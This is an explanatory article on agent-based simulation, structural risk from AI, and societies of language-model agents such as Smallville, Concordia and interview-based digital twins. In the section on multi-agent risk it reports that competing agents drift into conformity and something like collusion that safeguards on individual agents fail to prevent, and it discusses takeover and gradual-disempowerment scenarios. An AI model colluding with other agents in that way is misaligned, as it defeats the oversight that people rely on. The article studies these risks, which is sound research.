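# Simulated societies of language-model agents and what they can show about structural risk from AI

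## Agent-based simulation, structural risk and the proposal to join them

A simulated society of language-model agents is a computer simulation whose members act through a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each member, or agent, is a program in which the model chooses actions, usually with a written profile, a memory and a set of permitted actions. Researchers have built such societies since 2023. One of the earliest was a town of 25 agents, and some builders now report populations of a million or more. Most of this work aims to learn about people, but some AI safety researchers would like to use it to study harms that arise from interactions among many people, institutions and AI systems and can't be blamed on a single faulty model.

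The proposal joins two bodies of work that have little shared history. Agent-based modelling is a social science method that is about fifty years old and has long drawn criticism. Structural risk is a younger idea from AI governance, the field that studies how societies should manage AI.

### Growing a pattern from simple rules

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual agents follow local rules and the modeller observes the collective result. The classic example did not even need the computer. The economist Thomas Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, scattered 138 counters of two kinds, stars and zeros, at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, and left the other 70 squares empty. He then moved the counters by hand according to a rule about their immediate surroundings. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*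 (2026) gives the rule in modern notation. For each agent,

*s* = (neighbours of the same type) ÷ (all neighbours),

where the neighbours are whatever occupies the eight surrounding squares. An agent is satisfied if *s* is at least *T*, a threshold that is the same for everybody. In Schelling's main example *T* is one half.

A star with five neighbours, two of them stars, has an *s* of 0.4. This is too low, so it moves to the nearest empty square where at least half the neighbours are stars. The move changes *s* for other counters. If a star next to the vacated square had three stars among its six neighbours, just enough to stay, it now has two among five and must move too. The zeros next to that square have lost an unlike neighbour, so they are more likely to stay. The player keeps moving unsatisfied counters until every counter is satisfied.

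At the start of Schelling's game, 43 counters were unsatisfied. The average zero had 53% zeros among its neighbours and the average star 46% stars, about what chance would give. By the end of one run, the zeros' neighbours were five-sixths zeros and the stars' neighbours four-fifths stars, and the number of counters with no unlike neighbour had risen from 13 to 54. A different order of moves produced an even sharper division. The rule does not require this separation. A regular checkerboard of stars and zeros would satisfy every counter with exactly half its neighbours alike, but no individual move is chosen to produce that pattern. Separation on this scale is an emergent pattern, a collective regularity that arises from interaction and that the modeller did not write into any agent.

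The result is also very sensitive to the threshold. When counters need about a third of their neighbours to be alike, they end up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. When they need half, the ratio is more than four to one. Schelling's explanation is that a higher demand has several effects that compound: more counters are unsatisfied at the start, each one that moves settles among more of its own kind, and each move unsettles more counters that had been satisfied before. This feature of agent-based models should interest anyone worried about society-scale harm, since a modest change in individual behaviour can produce a very different society.

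It is much harder to infer preferences from the pattern they produce. In another version, the rule required each counter to have at least three of its own kind in the eight surrounding squares and treated an unlike neighbour the same as an empty square. The board ended up about as divided as before, with just over 75% like neighbours. Someone who saw only the finished board could not tell whether the rule represented people who objected to being outnumbered or people who merely wanted some neighbours of their own kind.

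Joshua Epstein's *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (1999) made this style of work a standard of explanation. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." In logical notation, this is ∀x(¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex), meaning that if nobody has generated a social regularity x from the local interactions of individual agents, nobody has explained how x came about. A proof that an arrangement is an equilibrium may explain why it lasts, but it doesn't explain how people with limited information would reach it.

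Epstein was careful to note that the converse of the motto does not hold. Growing a pattern yields only a candidate explanation, possibly a poor one. He gives the example of a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer leaves, then a piece of root. The picture looks right, but no real fern grows that way. When several sets of rules generate the same pattern, choosing among them requires evidence about individual behaviour.

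Epstein's own best case could be tested against such evidence, at least at the collective level. He worked with archaeologists to try to reproduce the history of the Kayenta Anasazi, who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona and vanished from it around 1300. The team reconstructed water, drought and maize yields year by year, placed simulated households where the real ones had stood in the year 800, and ran the simulation. The simulated population followed the main turning points, including a crash around 1300, but it was generally too large and never quite disappeared. Epstein suggested that the valley could perhaps have kept feeding some of its people, so something institutional or cultural may have made them leave. The model was useful there because the team could compare its results with an independent record of households and see where it was wrong.

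### Two old complaints

Most agent-based models have had no such record. This is one of the two standing objections to the method, and the other is that modellers make up the rules. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) trace both objections through the history of the field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*

Their objection to the rules is that modellers often assumed whatever seemed sensible to them, with no clear link to data or social theory. Schelling, for example, moved an unsatisfied counter to the nearest square that would satisfy it, while *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* moves it to a random empty square, suitable or not. Both rules are modellers' conventions, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either as a description of real neighbourhoods. Epstein's later answer, in *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), is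 to have the computer evolve the rules. The modeller supplies the target pattern and some primitive ingredients, and the program searches for agents that generate the pattern. This leaves less for the modeller to specify by hand, but the problem illustrated by the fern remains, since the search may well find several sets of rules that fit equally well.

The complaint about evidence concerns calibration and validation, which are easily confused. Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches known data. Validation means testing whether the model matches the real system on data that the modeller did not use to build it. Agent-based models have so many adjustable parts that a determined modeller can calibrate them to almost anything, so a good fit may mean very little. Many are also chaotic, meaning that small differences in the starting state lead to large differences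 later. Larooij and Törnberg report that attempts to replicate published models almost always failed, and that some published findings resulted from software bugs. From about 2010, social scientists with new digital data largely turned to analysing it directly.

Schelling's model had this problem too, partly because of how its admirers read it. Schelling said at the outset that he was leaving out organised discrimination and the economic sorting of rich from poor, and he acknowledged that his own mechanism might deserve the least concern of the three. Later readers often took the model for an account of American cities. Larooij and Törnberg object that it makes segregation look like the natural product of mutual dislike and leaves out redlining (the refusal of mortgages in black districts) and other institutional causes. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page from a researcher's online notebook,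 calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America actually began. Both judgements can be right. Schelling proved that a certain mechanism is sufficient to produce segregation, but historical evidence is needed to establish whether it operated in Chicago.

Language models have revived agent-based simulation because they seem to remove the need for made-up rules. An agent that can talk, remember and change its plans no longer needs a modeller to write "if fewer than half, move". Larooij and Törnberg suspect that this makes validation harder, because the modeller has replaced a readable rule with an opaque network of billions of parameters.

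### Harm without a culprit

The idea of structural risk comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They observed that people sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Structural risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives, institutions and interactions, without any single accident or misuse as its cause.

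Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A state that is sure it could strike back after an attack can wait in a crisis. But if AI made surveillance data much easier to process, rivals could track missile launchers and submarines that used to be safe. A government that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would then have a reason to escalate early, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would have raised the probability of war even if no AI system took part in the fighting, malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

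Later writers have drawn the boundary of structural risk in different places. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, includes social conditions that make AI more dangerous (such as a commercial race that leads to the release of an untested system), AI systems that disturb society, and feedback loops between the two. This definition is broad enough to cover most AI risks, and Kilian notes that some researchers think most AI risks are structural. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses a narrower definition, which covers harms that no human or AI intends and that build up slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time for a response.

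The most far-reaching structural risk in the current literature is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these systems serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work to run. For example, a state that depends on taxes from its citizens' labour has a motive to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI does the work, that motive weakens, and as one system drifts away from human interests, it can push the others to do the same. In the paper's account, this happens through a long series of decisions that each seem sensible to the firm or ministry making them, without a coup or a sudden leap in capability.

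### Why testing one model at a time misses it

Zwetsloot and Dafoe test whether a risk is structural by asking whether changing one agent's behaviour would remove the danger. Often the danger would stay about the same. They apply this test even to what seemed a purely technical failure, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. A better vision system would not have addressed their reasons for doing so. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

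AI safety research has concentrated on single systems because making even one advanced system safe is an unsolved problem. The DeepMind plan excludes structural risks because they are unlikely to have one technical solution, but says better alignment (making an AI system do what its designers intend) should help people carry out whatever remedies they choose. Kulveit and colleagues argue in effect that alignment is not enough, because a population of obedient systems, each serving an employer who wants to cut labour costs, could still bring about disempowerment.

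Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, though the systems will soon be interacting with one another. Their small experiment shows what such testing can miss. They had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, in a different style each time, and after every round they used it to answer ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That is a loss of roughly five points a round, which a test of a single rewrite might well miss. The figure will not carry over to current systems, because the model is old and nothing in the chain could check the original, but the way errors accumulate along a chain is more general.

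One example from outside the laboratory is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010. The market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while high-frequency trading programs drove volume to nearly eight times its level at the same hour the day before. Hammond and colleagues report that later research concluded the programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. Someone who inspected just one of these programs could easily have found it working as designed.

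Work with more recent language models points the same way. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that groups of agents competing for resources or making decisions together fall into conformity and something like collusion without being told to, and that safeguards on the individual agents do not prevent this. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety research should study the interaction itself. They call their programme generative safety and explicitly take Schelling and Epstein as their models. They see one advantage over studying people, which is that engineers can redesign the interaction protocol, meaning the rules that fix who sees what, who acts when and what is remembered.

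### The case for society-scale experiments

Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, argues for experiments that approximate a whole society in which many AI systems operate. Soto divides the arrival of AI into two steps. First, developers put agents with certain properties into certain positions. Then the agents interact with each other and with everyone else, perhaps with large consequences. Anyone who wants to influence the outcome has reason to understand both steps, but alignment research has mostly focused on the agents' properties.

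Soto argues that simulation is useful even where game theory might prove something, because some dynamics appear only at scale and in detail, and because researchers can use a simulation to find which simple statements are worth trying to prove. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Large and Complex Systems of Agents* sensibly suggests using game theory for a few parties with a great deal at stake in each encounter, and the methods of complex systems for very large numbers of encounters that may each matter little. Game theory therefore suits rival governments in a nuclear crisis, while complex-systems methods suit gradual disempowerment, which, if it happens, would come about through many hiring decisions and purchases.

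Soto claims three advantages for experiments with AI agents. They cost less than experiments with people and are easier to enlarge. They are more transparent, because everything happens inside a computer, where researchers can record it. Most important, in Soto's view, they can test the very agents that people are worried about. An experimenter could ask whether a society of fallible agents does better or worse when its members can make credible commitments, or how far a model should favour helpfulness over caution when some users are malicious. In the same experiment, the experimenter could change a trait in every agent, or only in a minority, and compare the results.

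The claim to transparency needs qualifying, because a complete log records what every agent wrote and did but not why the underlying model produced those words. Larooij and Törnberg call language models black boxes for this reason. Soto also holds that adding low-level detail will, on average, bring a simulation closer to the real system, but the history of agent-based models gives some reason to doubt this. More detail gives modellers more ways to fit the data, and the Anasazi model was valuable more because of the historical record than because of its detailed households.

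Hammond and colleagues want predictive models of how a network of people and AI systems changes as it grows or as its connections shift, using data from existing systems where possible. They would use such a model to study whether AI agents that can choose their partners come to prefer other AI agents, which might slowly push people to the edge of the network. They would also study which traits survive when users and developers keep the agents that perform well and discard the rest. They see the central difficulty as a trade-off between making a simulation realistic enough to predict the world and keeping it simple enough to analyse. A large population of the most advanced agents would cost too much, so they suggest taking a restricted domain and tuning small language models to imitate the large ones there. The imitation would have to remain accurate when the agents interact, because a small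 model that matches a large one on separate questions may still respond differently to a long quarrel or a persuasive neighbour.

### What the case depends on

The value of this work depends on how advanced AI will arrive, which is disputed. Many in AI safety have expected a rapid, centralised takeoff, in which one system passes some threshold of ability, improves itself quickly and gains a nearly complete strategic advantage over everybody else. In that case the properties of that one system would decide the future, and studying interactions would be a distraction. Soto tentatively expects a more dispersed development, with a great many moderately superhuman agents, but the argument does not depend on that forecast. Soto argues that nobody should be nearly certain of a centralised takeoff, and that a substantial chance of dispersed development is enough to justify the work. Soto adds that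 even if a single system eventually wins, earlier competition among many systems could shape what it is like.

Soto lists three conditions that seem necessary for the research to have an effect:

- no single system takes over;
- the alignment of individual agents goes well enough;
- sufficiently intelligent AI systems do not solve coordination problems by themselves.

The condition about alignment makes the proposal a complement to ordinary safety research, and Soto agrees that individual agents are the natural place to begin. The case for moving on to interactions is that so few people work on them. For the last condition, Soto gives a personal estimate, with no model behind it, of a 65% chance that intelligent AI systems, each faithful to its own principal, would still fail to resolve catastrophic conflicts automatically. The remark about competition before a winner emerges is slightly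 at odds with the list of conditions, because it implies that the research could matter even if the condition about takeover fails.

Soto acknowledges that limited computing power and the enormous number of possible societies will force researchers to extrapolate from a sparse sample of starting conditions. If the companies that develop AI keep their efficiency gains to themselves, they may be the only ones able to run the largest experiments cheaply. Some features of the world are also hard to imitate in a laboratory. Giving the agents access to the actual internet would add realism, but it becomes dangerous as the agents become more capable. Soto would sometimes accept that risk under close monitoring, and would also collect data from AI systems already in use, where experimenters have much less control.

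A large simulation produces far more conversation than any team can read, so other AI systems have to summarise and judge it. The conclusions can only be as reliable as those summaries and judgements.

Soto's most serious concern is that laboratory results may not transfer to the real world. Laboratory runs are shorter and simpler than the social processes they imitate, and some of the assumptions linking the two may never be testable. Soto expects the field to remain one of the less rigorous sciences and hopes that experiments will, at least for a while, grow faster than the complexity of society. Validation, already a problem for agent-based models, is harder here. Epstein's team could compare its simulation with five centuries of household data, but there is no record of a society in which AI systems do most of the work, and by the time one exists it will be late to use it as a warning.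 Hammond and colleagues ask for studies of how well simulations match real deployments, which are probably the nearest available substitute.

### People or AI agents

Soto's three advantages do not all apply to the same kind of experiment. Low cost is mainly a reason to replace human subjects. When researchers test the very agents they are worried about, those agents represent only themselves. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of language-model simulations, sets out four aims that researchers in this area pursue, and the same flaw in a prompt affects those aims differently.

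| Aim | What the result is about | If the prompt dictates the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Use language models as proxies for people, to test whether some factor elicits a behaviour | Human behaviour | The result is worthless |
| Test whether human social behaviour emerges spontaneously in language models | The AI itself | The result is worthless |
| Engineer an AI society to show a chosen behaviour | The engineered system | No harm, since prompting is the method |
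| Characterise how AI societies of any kind behave | AI societies | The prompt is part of what the researcher describes |

The top row describes human-proxy simulation, in which language-model agents stand in for people and the results are claims about human society. The other three rows describe AI-population experiments, which study the interacting AI agents themselves. The test for spontaneous behaviour is close to human-proxy simulation because it measures a machine against a human standard and researchers using it are often tempted to draw conclusions about people. *The PIMMUR Principles* audits studies in that row together with human-proxy studies, focusing on such conclusions.

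Agents that all run on the same language model tend to behave alike. In a human-proxy simulation this is a defect, because real populations have heterogeneity, meaning that behaviour varies among their members, and a simulated town without it may reach agreement where a real one would split. In an AI-population experiment, the same uniformity may be the finding. Hammond and colleagues expect many deployed agents to run on a small number of similar models and so to share their weaknesses, and adding artificial variety to the experiment would hide that danger.

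Simulations of structural risk usually need some agents to stand in for people and others to serve as examples of AI. A simulation of gradual disempowerment, for instance, needs workers, voters and consumers as well as the AI systems that replace them. If one language model plays both parts, the similarity among the AI systems may be realistic, but the similarity among the citizens is an error, and the collective result will generally depend on both.

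## How a language-model agent is built to act like a person

The simplest way to make a language model stand in for a citizen is to put a persona before a question. A persona is a description of someone (age, job, views, life history) that leads the model to answer as that person might. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They took thousands of real respondents from large American surveys, turned each one's politics, race, sex, income and age into a short first-person paragraph, and had the model continue the text. When prompted this way for a rich young conservative's four words about Democrats, GPT-3 produced "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist". The researchers called the resulting simulated population a silicon sample.

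There is a statistical reason for borrowing the backgrounds of real people. A model's training text comes disproportionately from certain groups, so its unprompted opinions don't represent a country. If *V* is a vote and *B* a background, the share of the population that casts vote *V* is

*P*(*V*) = Σ *P*(*V* | *B*) × *P*(*B*),

summed over all backgrounds. Argyle and colleagues take *P*(*B*), how common each background is, from a representative survey. They use the model only for *P*(*V* | *B*), how people of that background vote. This works only if the model has absorbed how ideas, attitudes and social background go together in real groups, a property they call algorithmic fidelity. In one test of it, 2,873 people read four-word lists and guessed who had written them. They attributed 61.7% of the human lists to a human, and 61.2% of the model's. Argyle and colleagues add that fidelity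 to a group does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) gave the idea an economist's justification in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. Economists have always deduced what *Homo economicus*, an imaginary and perfectly rational person, would do. Horton and colleagues propose a *Homo silicus*, whose behaviour researchers observe by running a language model. One of their examples uses a 1986 survey in which about 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 under six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and with four new prices, from $16 to $100. Left-wing personas objected more, and bigger increases drew more objections.

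GPT-4's training data may well have included accounts of the original survey, so they also translated the question into ten languages and had the model write new versions, such as one about a bakery before a holiday. They report that the pattern held, but they still regard such experiments as cheap pilots whose results need confirming in people. Their caution is supported by the lack of variation in the answers. In about half the combinations of persona and price, all 100 runs gave the same answer, whereas 100 real libertarians, for example, would be unlikely to agree so completely.

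An agent in a simulated society has to remember who said what the day before and act on it, unlike a silicon respondent, which answers one question and retains no memory of it.

### One decision in Smallville

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, supplied the memory. They put 25 agents in Smallville, a town in the style of the video game *The Sims*, with houses, a café, a college and shops, and ran them all on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each agent began as a paragraph. John Lin's makes him a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. The program cuts the paragraph up at its semicolons and stores the pieces as the agent's first memories. (Verbs such as "remember" are shorthand here for steps in a program, as Park and colleagues point out.)

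At 4:56 one simulated afternoon, John is home early from work and Eddy is taking a walk in the garden. The game server tells John's program about everything within a set distance of him. The program writes each item down as an English sentence, with the time, in John's memory stream, a list of everything the agent has perceived. After a day or two this list is far too long to put in a prompt, so the program has to choose what the language model will see. It searches the stream with two queries, one about John's relationship with Eddy and one about what Eddy is doing, and gives every memory a score:

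*score* = α₁ × *recency* + α₂ × *importance* + α₃ × *relevance*

All three weights are 1 in Smallville. Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. The language model rates importance as a whole number from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up) when the memory enters the stream. For relevance, the program turns the memory and the query into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the two texts are about similar things. It then rescales all three measures so that the lowest value of each becomes 0 and the highest 1.

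Suppose two of John's memories compete for space in the prompt. He tidied the pharmacy counter an hour ago, and Eddy told him nine hours ago about a composition due that week. John's least recently used memory is 30 hours old. Importance in his memory stream runs from 1 to 9, and similarity to the query from 0.1 to 0.9. These figures are invented, but the weights and the decay are from Smallville.

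| | Tidying the counter | Eddy's composition |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.995¹ = 0.995, rescaled 0.96 | 0.995⁹ = 0.956, rescaled 0.68 |
| Importance | 2, rescaled 0.13 | 5, rescaled 0.50 |
| Relevance | 0.30, rescaled 0.25 | 0.80, rescaled 0.88 |
| Score | 1.34 | 2.06 |

The composition scores much higher, although it is the older memory. When memories span only a few days, a decay factor slightly different from 0.995 would change little. On its own, 0.995 makes memories fade by only about 11% a day, but the rescaling stretches that narrow range over the whole scale, so recency falls almost in a straight line from the newest memory to the oldest.

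The program summarises the retrieved memories and puts the summary in a prompt with the time, the observation and a description of John, followed by the question of whether John should react and, if so, how. In Park and colleagues' example, the model outputs that John could ask Eddy about his composition. The program then rewrites John's plan for the rest of the day and generates his opening line. Eddy's program receives that line as a new observation and runs the same steps.

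John has a plan because the model chooses badly when it picks his actions one moment at a time. If the program only asks the model what Klaus Mueller, a student, should do now, Klaus has lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. So at the start of each day the program asks for an outline in five to eight parts, breaks it into hours and then breaks the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. It stores the plan in the memory stream, where later searches can find it.

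Agents form more general beliefs through a step called reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gives the model the 100 latest memories and prompts it for the three questions they could best answer. The program then retrieves memories for each question, prompts the model for five insights and the evidence for them, and stores the insights as new memories. With reflection, Klaus chose to spend an hour with Maria, who shares his interest in research, whereas without it he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew.

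When an agent acts, the program prompts the model to choose where the action should happen, first picking a building, then a room, then an object. Ordinary game software then walks the agent there. If Isabella Rodriguez makes an espresso at the café, the program prompts the model again for the coffee machine's new state, which changes from "off" to "brewing coffee".

### News of a party

Park and colleagues ran the town for two game days, at a cost of thousands of dollars. They gave Isabella the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party and made another agent, Sam Moore, a candidate for mayor. Nobody else knew about either at the start. By the end, 13 agents, counting Isabella, knew about the party, and 8, counting Sam, knew about the candidacy. The researchers traced each agent's knowledge to a particular conversation in its memory, so none of these agents had made it up. The share of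 pairs of agents who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%. Of the 12 agents besides Isabella who knew about the party, five came. Three of the others told the researchers they were busy, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

Nobody scripted who would tell whom, so the spread of the news is an emergent pattern. It is less clear how much this pattern reflects human societies, because companies train chatbots to be agreeable, and these agents were. Isabella rarely said no to a suggestion for her party, even when other agents proposed a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. She eventually said she was keenly interested in literature, which was not part of her character. News probably spreads unusually well in a town where everyone stops to chat and almost nobody refuses anything. If an agent's interests drift towards those of its neighbours, that is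 an error in a human-proxy simulation but a result worth reporting in an AI-population experiment.

Other mistakes came from memory. Tom knew he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but he wasn't sure there was a party. Isabella correctly recalled Sam's candidacy but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, which the model had learned in training about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. Agents also misunderstood how places work. They walked into an occupied bathroom because they assumed it held several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do, and they went into shops after closing time.

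To see which parts of the program mattered, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents after the two days and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. Each agent gave four sets of answers, one with the full program and three with progressively less access to its reflections, plans and observations. Crowd workers wrote a fifth set after watching a replay of the agent's life, answering in its voice. The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that extends chess ratings to games with many players. The full program scored 29.9. Without reflections it scored 26.9, without reflections and plans 25.6, and with no access to the memory stream 21.2. The crowd workers scored 23.0, which was not reliably different from the score of the agents without memory.

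Park and colleagues took the memories away only for the interview, so all four versions answered from the same two days of experience. They did not run a second town without reflection or planning to see whether the party would still happen. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still presents the loop of memory, reflection and planning as the design that makes such agents possible. It also states that without retrieval and reflection agents lose coherence within hours of simulated time, which is a stronger conclusion than those interviews can support.

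The raters could judge whether an answer was believable but not whether it was accurate, because John Lin does not exist and there is no fact about what he would say about the election. They could only check an answer against his memories and ask whether it sounded like him. The software beat the crowd workers on this test, even though theirs were the only answers that came from people. A simulated town could do very well on the same test and still give a badly wrong estimate of how fast news travels in a real town.

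### A game master for the world

Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, leaves much more of the world to a language model than Smallville does, whose map Park and colleagues drew by hand. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues borrowed Concordia's design from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which players say what they are trying to do and a game master tells them what happens. A Concordia agent states its attempted action in a sentence such as "Alex makes breakfast". The game master, also a program that uses a language model, determines whether the attempt succeeds, records the outcome in an event statement and sends each agent a description of what it can now observe. It also settles conflicts, such as when two agents try to take the same thing.

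A model that only continues a story could easily let someone spend the same $20 twice. Concordia addresses this with grounded variables, which are quantities, such as money, that the experimenter declares in advance. The game master records these variables, updates them after each action and can reject a payment larger than the agent's balance. It can use conventional software where accuracy matters, such as a physical or financial model, or a real phone app.

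The agent's program works through three questions from the political scientists March and Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? Separate components retrieve memories and write a short text about each aspect of the agent, and an experimenter can add others, such as one that reports the agent's finances. The agent is supposed to act appropriately for someone of its kind, and nothing in the design makes it maximise a payoff.

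The library makes it easy to describe an entire social situation in English, but this also makes it harder to tell what caused an outcome. In one example, a small-town election, some agents run for mayor and another runs a smear campaign against a candidate. If that candidate loses, it might be because of how the voters' programs reacted to the rumour, or because the game master decided that the rumour reached a lot of people. Grounded variables keep the records accurate, but the model still makes judgements such as how far a rumour spreads. Vezhnevets and colleagues say researchers have no agreed way to interpret simulations of human populations, and they think finding out when the results carry over to real life should be the field's highest priority.

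### Agents made from real people

Researchers can measure an agent's accuracy when it represents a real person who can answer the same questions. Joon Sung Park, first author of *Generative Agents*, later led a study that built such agents for 1,052 American adults (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* is the paper's current title. It was first called *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and then *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. The newest version, from November 2026, repeats the tests with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic.

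A recruitment firm chose the participants to match the adult population on age, gender, race, region, education and political party. They came from an online panel of volunteers, so the sample is not random. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. It followed a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project, starting with the participant's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. The average transcript contains about 6,500 words spoken by the participant.

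Afterwards the participants answered the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They played five economic games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much to share with a stranger, and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. This second round shows how consistent each person's responses are, which limits how well any agent can be expected to predict them.

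The agents are much simpler than the inhabitants of Smallville. They don't plan a day, and they don't need a retrieval score because the whole interview transcript fits in the prompt, along with an instruction to imitate the person. The 2024 version, which ran on GPT-4o, added notes on the transcript that the model had written in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For comparison, the team made agents from demographic data alone, from a paragraph participants wrote about themselves, from their survey answers, and from the interview and survey together. The team never gave an agent the answer it had to predict, and removed survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

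Much of the discussion of this study relies on normalised accuracy, which is the agent's accuracy divided by the person's consistency on the retest. If someone repeats 80% of their answers after two weeks and their agent gets 68% right, the normalised accuracy is 0.85. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the values from an earlier version as 0.83 for interview agents, 0.86 for agents based on both interview and survey, and 0.74 for demographic agents. The division makes sense because an agent can't be expected to predict answers that the person would change within two weeks. But it makes mediocre predictions look good, as the raw survey results from the 2026 version show. The last column rescales accuracy so that always giving the sample's most common answer counts as 0% and the retest counts as 100%.

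| Prediction | Correct answers | Divided by the retest | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.44 | below 0 |
| Most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Agent from demographic data | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Agent from interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Agent from interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

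A method that gives everyone the same answers has a normalised accuracy of 0.75, and the demographic agents barely improve on it, at 0.76. An interview agent scores 0.87 but still gets three answers in ten wrong, and its score is only halfway between that of giving everyone the same answers and that of matching the person's own consistency. The gap between 0.76 and 0.87 understates how much the interviews help, because the demographic agents capture almost nothing about the individual, whereas the interview agents capture a good deal.

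Normalisation also treats people's inconsistency and agents' errors as equivalent, though they can affect group averages differently. When people change an answer after two weeks, much of the change is probably random and cancels out in a large group, whereas agents' errors may lean the same way across the sample. Park and colleagues found that demographic agents misjudge average answers, and that adding interviews and surveys removed only about half of this bias. The bias matters more for a simulated electorate than individual errors do, because adding more agents would not remove it.

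The team also trained decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, on other participants' answers to the questions being tested. Given a person's demographics and other survey answers, the trees got 72.6% right, about the same as the best agents that relied on a prompt alone. A smaller language model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 75.2% after similar training with interviews and surveys. So a statistical model trained on a good dataset can predict people's answers about as well as a prompted agent. The agent's advantage is that it can also answer questions for which no such dataset exists, and a simulated society would rely on this ability.

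### Opinions and choices

The results differ a lot between tasks. On personality, the correlation between agents and people rose from 0.73 with demographic data to 0.86 with interview and survey combined, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test themselves. On the economic games, the extra information didn't help. The average error was 0.27 for demographic agents and 0.29 for the combined ones, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The agents played more like a rational player who maximises earnings than real people did, and adding a two-hour interview about the person's life did not reliably change that.

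Other researchers call this kind of agent a digital twin. One large dataset for building them, Twin-2K-500, holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to several hundred questions on personality, cognition and economic preferences. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that twins made from it are right about 72% of the time, or 0.88 after normalisation, close to the figures for the interview agents. As with the interview agents, the normalised score doesn't show how well one could predict the answers without knowing the person.

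*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) makes that comparison on predictions unlike the material used to build the twins. Twins with rich individual data had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins with demographic data alone, a difference well within chance. Random answers scored 0.629 because the measure gives credit for near misses. The paper concludes that twins may mostly rely on demographic stereotypes.

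Park and colleagues found that interviews clearly helped on the General Social Survey, and the most likely explanation for the different findings is that the tasks differ. A two-hour interview about family, work, race and politics reveals a lot about a person's attitudes, even if the interviewer never asks the exact survey question, but it may reveal very little about how they would divide $10 with a stranger. If so, the economic games in Park and colleagues' own study agree with the less favourable result.

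A more modest use of twins is to let them answer only when they are likely to be right. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested this with crowd workers who fill in surveys. The system accepted the twin's answer when the model gave it a probability of at least roughly 75%, and otherwise passed the question to the worker. The twins handled about half the questions and missed the worker's own answer by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. That error is hard to judge without knowing how far off a fixed guess would be. A simulated society has no workers to take the remaining questions, so its agents must act even when the model gives no option a high probability.

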